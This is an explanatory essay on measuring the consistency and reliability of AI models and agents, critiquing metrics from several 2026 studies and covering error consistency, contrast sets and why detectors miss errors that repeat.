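Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest were Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA questions require several steps of web browsing, file handling or calculation, and people typically score above 90% on them. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the 26 verified ones.

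Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model supported it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Novikova and colleagues warn that high temperatures can exaggerate inconsistency, but Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise their accuracy.

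They then changed the conditions. In one test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. In another, they introduced a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, into 20% of the agent's tool calls, and a retry might or might not succeed. In a third, they changed the format of dates and field names. For each change, the robustness score was the retention ratio, capped at 1. The agent also rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability depends on how well the confidence ratings matched the results. Consistency combines outcomes with how similar the agent's actions and costs were from run to run.

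Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, though they say other differences between the tests may contribute.

Results differed across the parts of the score. Most agents coped well with faults and new formats but varied widely in how well they handled paraphrases. On GAIA, casual rewording caused large drops for several models. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Recent models gave better estimates of their overall success rate. The researchers judged that outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

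The study used only two benchmarks, and only one software framework per benchmark to turn models into agents, which limits what its results can show. The researchers also had to repair their GAIA set-up before the final version. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online table of results, describes how agents could find the correct answers in a file or on public websites. Such a leak could raise both accuracy and consistency, since an agent that copies the answer will tend to give the same one every time.

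### Does failure raise the score?

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more consistent because larger models have more ways of solving a task, and so vary more between runs. This is plausible, but smaller models may also get higher outcome consistency scores because they fail more tasks on every run, which the formula counts as consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues found that some models became more consistent as tasks got harder across GAIA's three difficulty levels. They say the likely reason is that low accuracy led to consistent failure. Other models became less consistent as tasks got harder.

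Some of the effect is unavoidable. The average of a set of squares is never less than the square of their average, so an agent with overall success rate a must have

C_out ≥ (2a − 1)².

An agent with a 50% success rate can get any outcome consistency score from 0 to 1. At a 10% success rate the score cannot fall below 0.64, and at 5% it cannot fall below 0.81. A very weak agent is therefore certain to get a fairly high score, however erratic it is on the few tasks it sometimes solves.

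The tracker's figures fit this pattern. The four most accurate of the 15 agents (75% to 80%) also have the four highest outcome consistency scores (0.81 to 0.87). The next ten, with accuracies between 28% and 71%, score 0.55 to 0.73. The least accurate agent solves 16.7% of its tasks but has the fifth-highest consistency score, 0.80. It also has a perfect 1.00 for robustness to faults, because it had little accuracy to lose.

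That agent still comes last in overall reliability, at 0.69, but mainly because its confidence ratings were so poor. Better ratings alone would have raised its rank. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. If the agent had reported zero confidence every time, that average would have equaled its success rate of 0.167, and it would have scored 0.83 for predictability instead of 0.43. Its overall reliability would then have been 0.82, seventh of the 15, even though it solved no more tasks. An agent that predicts its own failure is certainly better than one that claims success, but it is still of little use for the work.

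The paper's appendix describes outcome consistency as normalised by the largest variance possible "at a given accuracy level". According to the appendix, this separates random variation from overall capability. But the printed formula divides by 0.25 at every accuracy level, as the paper's main table correctly states.

The appendix wording probably survives from an earlier version. Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page that defines the study's metrics, still gives the formula from the preprint:

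1 − s²/(p(1 − p)),

where s² is the variance estimated by dividing by K − 1 rather than K. (The original adds a tiny constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero.) This does adjust for the success rate, but it cannot work. Four successes in five runs give p(1 − p) = 0.16 and s² = 0.20. The result is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software then rounded up to 0. The same happened on every task where the five runs did not all agree, so the old score was simply the share of tasks with five successes or five failures.

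After readers reported the problem, Princeton traced it to the division by K − 1, but that explains only part of it. Dividing by K would have given 0.16/0.16 = 1, and the score would still have been 0. When results can only be success or failure, the success rate on a task completely determines the variance, so adjusting for the success rate leaves nothing to measure. The smooth scale came from the new denominator of 0.25, which also removed the adjustment for accuracy.

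An evaluator who wants such an adjustment can make it at the level of the whole test. Write a for the overall success rate and compute

1 − [average of p_t(1 − p_t)] / [a(1 − a)].

This gives 0 to an agent that succeeds equally often on every task and 1 to an agent that always solves the same tasks and always fails the rest. It is undefined (0/0) for the agent that always fails, which seems right because that agent's success doesn't vary. On the tracker's figures, it moves the agent with 16.7% accuracy from fifth place to about twelfth. The calculation is rough, since those figures average two benchmarks, and the differences between places are small.

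### Should reliability have its own score?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy alone does not show what kind of failures an agent has. In *New Paper*, an essay on the study's preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish the rate of failures from their nature. If an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable group of tasks, developers can investigate it and an operator can avoid using it for those tasks. Neither is possible if the failures fall on different tasks in each run.

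They reply to two objections. One is that reliability will come with better accuracy, since a perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent. They accept this for perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant in practice, because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests. Short of perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can still differ in ways that matter. In the essay they estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a concern.

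The other objection is that consistency is sometimes unwelcome. A brainstorming assistant that always produces the same ideas isn't very useful. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can weight parts of the score differently or leave them out.

The essay also lists reasons the researchers might be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Reliability may also be growing slowly only in comparison with accuracy, since extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. The researchers doubt that the trend will stay linear, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

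Their reply about perfect accuracy seems right, but the same argument applies to zero accuracy. An agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent, and near-total failure is common on new and difficult tests, while perfect accuracy is rare. The essay's practical advice to report reliability alongside accuracy, without replacing one with the other, is sound because it avoids this problem.

### When performance predicts consistency

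A second 2026 study, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues), made nearly the opposite recommendation. It tested nine open-weight language models, which anyone can download, on 100 examples from each of six datasets. These ranged from IMDB, where a model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The others were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), MMLU and its harder version MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects), and RewardBench.

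Every example appeared in 24 configurations, which covered every combination of two paraphrases, two or four worked examples in the prompt, three noise conditions (one without noise), and two temperatures. The whole experiment took 129,600 model runs.

The main measure, output consistency, is the share of examples that are robust, meaning the model gives the same answer in all 24 configurations. Performance, a model's average accuracy on a dataset, explained 92.4% of the variation in output consistency. The fitted line had a slope of 1.05, so a ten-point increase in accuracy was associated with an increase of about 10.5 points in consistency. On IMDB, where all nine models scored between 95% and 97%, output consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. GPQA had the lowest average accuracy, 45%, and the lowest consistency.

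Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that a model's robustness on a task comes mainly from its competence at that task, and little from general properties of the model. Models should therefore become more robust on a task as they master it, and researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. They also suggest that very strong performance on a task indicates that a model is ready to be used for it.

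Their definition counts agreement on a wrong answer as robust. The constant-answer program from the 400-question test, which always picks option B, would have 25% accuracy and 100% output consistency. Any conclusion that a consistent model is fit for use therefore depends on the pattern among these nine models, because the measure alone does not rule out a model that repeats its mistakes.

However, the same choice makes the correlation between accuracy and robustness more informative. If Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had counted only examples that a model answered correctly in all 24 configurations, the robustness score could never have exceeded the model's average accuracy. Low accuracy would have forced low robustness, and a strong correlation would have been partly a result of the scoring method. Under the measure they used, weak models could have scored high by repeating wrong answers,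 but they did not. The results closely matched the original ones when the researchers counted only consistently correct answers, so agreement on wrong answers evidently contributed little in this sample.

### What the random baseline assumes

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the models' high consistency with a random baseline to show that it was not due to chance. The baseline is the probability that a model would answer consistently in all 24 configurations if its chance of success in each equaled its overall performance. For a model with accuracy a, that is essentially a^24, or about 48% at 97% accuracy and 0.5% at 80%. The models exceeded the baseline on every dataset, by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 on BoolQ.

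The comparison is weaker than these margins suggest. The baseline is calculated as if all questions were equally hard and each configuration were an independent draw, but some questions are easier than others for any model. Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 40 right each time. Its accuracy is 80% and its output consistency is about 60%, almost 60 points above the baseline of half a percent, even though it is as erratic as possible on 40% of the test. The constant-answer program would beat the baseline by even more.

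A more demanding test would compare these results with the same model's answers to an unchanged prompt. If the evaluator ran each question 24 times with one wording and one temperature, some answers would vary anyway. Any extra disagreement across the 24 configurations would then be the effect of changing the configuration.

The weak baseline does not affect the correlation, but much of the correlation comes from comparing easy datasets with hard ones. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, average accuracy ranges from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA. Within a dataset, models with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in performance, but their output consistency was 78% and 56%, respectively. With 100 questions, sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

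Average accuracy can stay flat while a model's answers change. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also tested whether the number of worked examples, noise, paraphrasing or temperature affected average accuracy. On GPQA, none of them had a statistically significant effect. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have thought the models were steady, although they changed their answers most on this dataset.

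### How far do the two studies conflict?

The two papers define consistency differently, and neither discusses the other. Rabanser and colleagues measure whether repeated runs have the same result, success or failure, while Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measure whether the runs give the same answer. The two measures differ when a system gives several different wrong answers, as the scores for a single question show.

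| Behaviour over repeated attempts | Outcome consistency | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Same right answer every time | 1 | 1 |
| Same wrong answer every time | 1 | 1 |
| A wrong answer every time, but not always the same one | 1 | 0 |
| Right half the time | 0 | 0 |

A model that gives a different wrong answer each time it attempts a task that is too hard for it will therefore raise the average outcome consistency and lower the average output consistency. The two research teams could test the same weak model and report opposite relations between accuracy and consistency.

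The studies also differ in design. Rabanser and colleagues ran commercial models on tasks with many steps and measured consistency by repeating the same task. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave open-weight models classification questions with short answers and varied the prompt. They caution that their results may not apply to other kinds of task or to closed models. A small misreading at the start of a GAIA task can send an agent to the wrong website and spoil every later step, which cannot happen when the whole task is to label a film review.

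There is little direct contradiction between the two teams' factual claims. The four most accurate agents on Princeton's tracker were also the most consistent, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would expect. The two gpt-oss models had almost the same accuracy on BoolQ but very different consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues say can happen. Both teams accept that a model that is nearly perfect on a task will be consistent on it.

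The main disagreement is about what evaluators should do, and Rabanser and colleagues have the better case, at least for agents. A correlation across datasets can help an evaluator guess how consistent a model will be, but the guess may be off by 20 points, as with the gpt-oss models. Even on IMDB, where accuracy was near 97%, the models changed their answer at least once on 6% to 19% of the reviews. Changes at that rate would matter to someone sorting insurance claims, even if they may not when sorting film reviews.

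### Scores that would expose a stalled agent

Suppose two agents, D and E, each attempt 100 tasks five times. Agent D solves four tasks every time, 12 tasks once and the other 84 never. Agent E solves 60 tasks every time, 25 tasks four times, five tasks once and the other ten never. In the table, a task counts as solved if at least three of its five runs succeeded.

| Measure | Agent D | Agent E |
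|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency, all tasks | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Success rate | 6.4% | 81% |
| pass^5 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Consistency on solved tasks | 1.00 (4 tasks) | 0.81 (85 tasks) |
| Consistency on unsolved tasks | 0.92 (96 tasks) | 0.79 (15 tasks) |

D has the higher outcome consistency but the lower success rate, and pass^5 shows how much work each agent can be trusted to finish every time. Both success rate and pass^5 are needed because very different agents can have the same pass^5. A pass^5 of 0.33 could come from an agent that always solves a third of its tasks and never the rest, which has a success rate of 33%, or from one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task.

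Splitting consistency by solved and unsolved tasks shows that D's high score came mostly from the 96 of its 100 tasks that it usually or always fails. The number of tasks in each group has to appear beside the score, because D's perfect 1.00 on solved tasks describes only four of them. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make a similar distinction in their appendix, where they mark whether an example whose score never varied was always right or always wrong.

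On multiple-choice tests, evaluators should also compare pass^k with the score of the best constant answer. The constant-answer program gets the same quarter of the questions right on every run, so its pass^k stays at 0.25 however large k is, whereas a program that guesses afresh each time has a pass^5 of about 0.001.

The results on unsolved tasks also help in deciding whether to try again. On tasks that E solved once in five attempts, an operator who can check the result, for example by running a program's tests, might let E make several attempts and keep one that works. More attempts are much less likely to help on the 84 tasks that D never solved, although an agent with a 1% chance of success would also usually fail five times in a row.

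## Is the system repeating the same failures?

Suppose two systems, F and G, each answer 100 multiple-choice questions and then answer reworded versions of the same 100. Both get 40 right each time. F gets the same 40 right both times, while G gets only 15 of its original 40 right again, plus 25 that it missed the first time. To see the difference, an evaluator has to pair each question with its reworded version and count how many results changed.

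System F:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong before | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

System G:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Wrong before | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

F and G have identical totals, so every measure that uses only the two accuracies gives them the same value. Both have a retention ratio of 1.00, for example. Only the inner cells differ, because F's result stayed the same on 100 questions and G's on 50.

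Fifty out of 100 may sound like a fair amount of stability, but chance alone would produce about as much. A system that is right 40% of the time, with no connection between its two attempts, will be right both times on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of questions and wrong both times on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, which makes 52% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences, measures agreement beyond that level:

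κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp),

where p_obs is the observed share of unchanged results and p_exp the share expected by chance. F gets (1 − 0.52)/0.48 = 1, and G gets (0.50 − 0.52)/0.48 ≈ −0.04. With 100 questions, chance typically moves kappa by about 0.1 in either direction, so G's value is no different from zero. Knowing which questions G got right before the rewording is no help in predicting which ones it gets right afterwards.

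Raw agreement is most misleading for weak systems. A system that solves five questions out of 100, and then five different ones, gets the same result on 90 of the 100, but its kappa is −0.05.

Rewording the questions may not have caused the changes in G's results, since as many results might change if G were run on the original questions again.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, brought kappa into the study of image recognition to find out whether people and neural networks recognise objects in the same way. Accuracy can't show this, because two observers may make equally many mistakes on different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues marked each response as right or wrong, computed kappa for pairs of observers who had seen the same pictures, and called the result error consistency. An evaluator can apply the same formula to one system before and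 after a shift, as long as the items can be paired.

One experiment used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Error consistency was 0.33 between people, 0.07 between people and the network ResNet-50, and 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. The two networks largely failed on the same pictures, and these were mostly not the ones that people found hard. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) later added confidence intervals to a benchmark of this kind. The gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between individual vision models were too small to separate from noise.

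Geirhos and colleagues warn that high error consistency is necessary but not sufficient to show that two observers share a strategy. For example, two sorting programs can use different algorithms and always produce the same list. F's kappa of 1 therefore means that F gets the same questions wrong in both conditions, but possibly for different reasons.

Klein and colleagues interpret intermediate values of kappa as the share of results the system would have to copy from the first test if it drew the rest at random at its usual success rate. This interpretation assumes that accuracy is the same in both conditions. For example, a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to copying half the results and redrawing the other half.

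This reading does not hold when accuracy changes. Suppose a system falls from 80 right answers out of 100 to 40, and all 40 are questions it had also solved before. It has repeated all 20 of its old failures. But its observed agreement is 60% and its expected agreement is 44%, so kappa is 0.29, the highest value possible with those two accuracies.

Kappa is also unreliable when accuracy is at or near zero. If a system fails every question in both conditions, observed and expected agreement are both 1, and kappa is 0/0. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) states that two models that are always wrong have a perfect score of 1, but its printed formula gives 0/0. If the system fails every question in only one condition, kappa is 0 regardless of its results in the other. Simulations by Klein and colleagues show that estimates are also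 too low, on average, when accuracy is close to zero and the test is short. A stalled system is likely to have accuracy this low, and its transition table is then more useful than the kappa computed from it.

### Comparing the wrong answers

Error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right. If a system calls a bear a cat before the shift and a book after it, that counts as agreement. F would have a kappa of 1 whether it repeated the same wrong option on each of the 60 failed questions or picked a new wrong option at random each time.

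*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) proposed two measures based on the wrong answers. One of them, misclassification agreement, is kappa computed only on the items that were wrong both times, using the labels the system gave. It suits tasks with fixed categories, such as naming animals. It cannot score the program that always answers B, because observed and expected agreement are both 1 and the result is again 0/0.

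The other measure, class-level error similarity, compares how often each category is mistaken for each of the others. It does not need paired items, so an evaluator can use it when the pictures after the shift are all new. It can show that a system still tends to label dogs as wolves, but not that it still mislabels a particular dog.

In multiple-choice tests the letters have no fixed meaning, and Goel and colleagues designed a measure for this case called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Two answers agree only if they name the same option. The full version uses the probability that a model assigns to each option. If the evaluator has only the chosen answers, the agreement expected by chance on four-option questions is

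p_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3,

where a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies. The division by three is there because two unrelated wrong answers will coincide one time in three. For F this gives 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28. If F repeats all its wrong answers, its score is 1. If it picks wrong options at random, about 20 of the 60 will match, observed agreement is 0.60, and the score is (0.60 − 0.28)/0.72 = 0.44.

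CAPA also still works when a system gets every question wrong, provided each question has more than two options. With four options, the expected agreement between wrong answers is one third, so a system that repeats every wrong answer scores 1 and one that picks its wrong answers at random scores about 0. This makes CAPA the better choice for a system that gets almost every question wrong.

When wrong answers keep coinciding, something in the question, the system or the test equipment must be causing the pattern. Scattered errors suggest guessing. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people's mistakes on increasingly distorted pictures. People agreed least, both on which pictures they got wrong and on the wrong labels they gave, when the distortion was so severe that accuracy had fallen to chance. With little left in the picture to go on, they made different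 guesses.

### Errors that survive every retry

Many tools for catching a language model's mistakes ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. They rely on wrong answers differing from one another. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on eight datasets covering question answering, summarising and writing database queries. They found that a correct answer generally resembles the model's other answers more than an incorrect one does.

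In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that such tools miss. They first record the model's greedy answer, the one it produces when randomness is turned off. If this is wrong, they draw 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. The error is self-consistent if all 15 mean the same as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. To compare meanings, a separate language-inference step checks whether the greedy answer and each new answer imply each other.

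In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia and school-science questions, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. For instance, if a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 10 of each, the self-consistent share doubles from 25% to 50%.

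Tan and colleagues then measured how well several detectors separate wrong answers from right ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The ranges cover four models and both datasets.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
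|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement in meaning among repeated answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Answer probability | Probability the model gave to its own words | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Self-assessment | Model's stated probability that the answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe | Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe with a second model | The same, plus a second model's internal activity | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

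The result for semantic entropy is almost true by definition. The researchers selected these errors because the answers agreed, so a detector based on disagreement had nothing to detect. Values fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary a little, which makes the errors look safer. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't depend on disagreement and still did worse.

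Adding a second model helped because different models often make different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap may be higher for newer pairs of models, since Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

### What the 2026 studies add

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 for each question. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. It was wrong in 52% of all GPT-4.1's GPQA cases, so high agreement barely lowered the risk of error. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confidently wrong answer to every student who asked,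 although each student had written their own prompt. (Only two or three students tried each question, on average.)

The students had not recorded which version of the model they used. In a smaller repeat with fixed versions, GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent but no more accurate than those of a smaller model in the same family. An exploratory check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7 from 2026, suggested the same pattern.

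Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked whether written-out reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. The study used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning stage, so the model itself stayed the same in each comparison. Each model answered every problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

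C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If six wrong answers split into groups of four, one and one, C is 12/30 = 0.40.

With reasoning turned on, C rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the smaller model on GPQA, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Some of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly that all ten point the same way. C also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. However, reasoning also made problems on which fewer than half the answers were right about 2.7 times less common. The failures were therefore fewer but more uniform, much as Tan and colleagues found for larger models.

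Having a model review its own work may not help much either. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. The models whose judgments matched their output more often also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes. This evidence is fairly weak because the link appears across models but not across topics within one model, ten models is a small sample, and a model that tends to say yes would look self-consistent on some of the tests.

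### Finding the cause

A block of identical failures may come from the system or from the test. Five causes are common enough to check for every time.

| Possible cause | Observation that separates it from the others |
|---|---|
| One answer given to everything | A single answer dominates the tally whatever the question. If the evaluator shuffles the options, the system keeps choosing the same position. |
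| A shortcut that ignores the relevant input | The answers vary, but they follow an irrelevant feature, such as which option is longest. Changing that feature changes the answer, and changing the relevant facts does not. |
| A missing skill | The system responds to the relevant facts but also fails new questions that need the same skill. It passes similar questions that do not need it, and succeeds when given the missing step. |
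| A broken tool or parser | The saved response is right but the recorded answer is blank or different, or the tool returns the same fault when a person calls it directly. |
| A wrong answer key | The software recorded the answer correctly, and experts who have not seen the key reach the same answer as the system. |

Checking the grading software's parser first makes sense because reading 20 saved responses takes a few minutes. Althoubi separated responses that the parser could not interpret from wrong answers. Before this clean-up, one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options.

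Shuffling the answer options is nearly as easy. When Ding ran a check of this kind, which Althoubi cites, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so position evidently accounted for part of the agreement. If a system simply favors one letter, its repeated failures are weak evidence about its knowledge of the subject.

Wrong answer keys are harder to confirm. Several models choosing the same "wrong" answer is a good reason to recheck the question, but the models may share a misconception. Xu and colleagues similarly note that a popular wrong option in an exam can mean that students misunderstood the course or that the question is ambiguous. Someone has to work through the question without looking at the key. The faulty airline tasks in τ-bench show that this check is worth the effort.

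A missing skill, a shortcut, and a rule that was correct until conditions changed can all look the same in the transition table, so the evaluator has to alter the questions to tell them apart. Suppose a system fails every question about discounted prices. If it still gives the full price when the discount changes from 10% to 50%, it is ignoring the discount. If its answer changes with the discount but is always wrong, it is probably using the discount in a faulty calculation, and showing it the correct formula should help.

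A block may also have several causes. Suppose 12 of F's 60 failures were right answers that the parser had cut short, and another three were right answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. F's true score would be 55 in both conditions, leaving 45 failures to explain. The evaluator should also check some of the answers marked right, since errors in the key can give credit for wrong answers.

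### When fixed failures are easier to guard against

When a system repeats the same failures, an operator can learn which tasks it fails and keep it away from them, an advantage that Rabanser and colleagues stressed in their work on agents. Suppose an operator uses F and G only on the questions each solved in the first test. After the rewording, F gets all 40 of its questions right. G gets 15 of its 40 right (37.5%), slightly worse than its success rate on the questions the operator held back (25 out of 60, or 42%).

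For this to work outside a test, the operator must be able to recognise the difficult cases before seeing the results. A list of 60 failed questions doesn't show which new ones F will fail. Suppose the operator notices that most of F's failures involve reading a table and sends all such questions to a person. If this rule catches 54 of the 60 failures and also diverts four questions that F would have solved, F gets 36 of the remaining 42 right, or 86%. But a person now has to handle 58 of the 100 questions, so F may not be worth running.

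The rule also has to keep working the next time conditions change. F's failures stayed the same when the wording changed, but they might change if the questions came from another country or the tables were photographs. An operator can test whether the rule still works by checking a random sample of the questions it lets through.

Unidentified failures are usually harder to deal with when they repeat than when they vary from run to run. Suppose a system gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the right answer will win a vote given enough attempts, and the disagreement is a warning. If the other 60% of attempts all give the same wrong answer, that answer will usually win instead. If every attempt gives the same wrong answer, neither voting nor a check for disagreement will reveal the problem. The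 operator would need evidence from outside the system, such as an answer key, a program that can test the result, or a person who knows the subject.

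## Does the answer change when it should?

Most of the changes so far, such as rewording a question or blurring a picture, leave the right answer the same, so a good system keeps its answer. But a system whose output does not depend on the question will keep its answer too. To detect such a system, the evaluator also needs to make changes that alter the right answer.

Testing a model only with changes that shouldn't affect the answer can be misleading, as a recent experiment shows. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends of the line. Each problem had an equivalent version with some statements reversed ("Bob is behind Amy"). The invariance score is the share of pairs whose two answers match, including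 pairs where both are wrong. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 on lines of 2,048 people, at four settings for how much it reasons before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, equivalent | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| High | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

The low setting has the highest invariance and the lowest accuracy. Half the right answers were "yes", but the chance-corrected agreement that Jiang and Zhai report for this setting (0.05) implies that the model gave one of the two answers about 90% of the time. Two unrelated answers with that bias would agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, almost exactly the observed figure. (On lines of up to 1,024 people, the high setting scored above 99% on both versions.)

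When there is no answer key, evaluators can make changes that shouldn't affect a model's answer and check that it stays the same. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 situations, then added unrelated stories, details or chat histories. The lists kept much the same meaning, and they conclude that the models can pick out the right features despite irrelevant material. That conclusion depends on the premise that models do well on the clean cases, which they take from earlier studies, because a model that listed harm, fairness and honesty every time would be just as stable. An evaluator could test for this without a key by changing a fact that matters, such as whether somebody gave consent, and checking that the list changes.

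### Tests for staying and tests for moving

*Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted two kinds of test from software engineering. In an invariance test, the evaluator makes a change that should not affect the output, and the model fails if its output changes by more than a set tolerance. In a directional expectation test, the evaluator makes a change that should move the output in a known way or to a known answer. Neither test needs the right answer to the original item, so evaluators can run both on unlabelled text. CheckList also includes small labelled sets of simple examples, which check directly whether a model has a basic skill.

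Two of their tests measured how well BERT and RoBERTa, language models of that period, could tell whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates. Both models had about 91% accuracy on the standard test. The first test, an invariance test, replaced a name in both questions, which should not change the answer. BERT failed 11.8% of the time and RoBERTa 9.4%. The second test replaced the name in only one question, which should make the answer "not duplicate", because a question about Donald Trump does not duplicate one about John Green. BERT failed this test 35.1% of the time and RoBERTa 30.1%. The first test alone would have made both models look considerably better than they were.

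A system that never changes its answer can still pass a directional test. In one sentiment test, Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines and counted a failure only if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. A program that gives every tweet the same score passes. Similarly, a program that always answers "not duplicate" passes both name tests. It would fail another of their tests, which pairs a question with its own paraphrase, where the right answer is "duplicate". The evaluator therefore needs edits that should change the answer in different directions, or has to require the right answer both before and after the edit.

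### Scoring the original and its edits together

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, took the second course. They had researchers who knew ten language datasets well make small edits to test items, usually ones that changed the right answer. An item's edited versions form its contrast set. A model earns credit for contrast consistency only if it gets every version right, including the original:

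consistency = 1 if f(x′) = y′ for every version x′ with right answer y′, and 0 otherwise.

If two versions of a question have different right answers and a program must get both right to score, one that always gives the same answer scores zero. A program that guesses randomly between two options on each version gets both right a quarter of the time.

The models were at or near the best of their day. Four of the ten results show how widely they varied.

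| Task | Score on original test | Score on edited items | Whole sets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Working out sentence structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3% |

The last column depends partly on set size. BoolQ had nearly five edits per set and IMDb had one, so a full BoolQ set was harder to complete.

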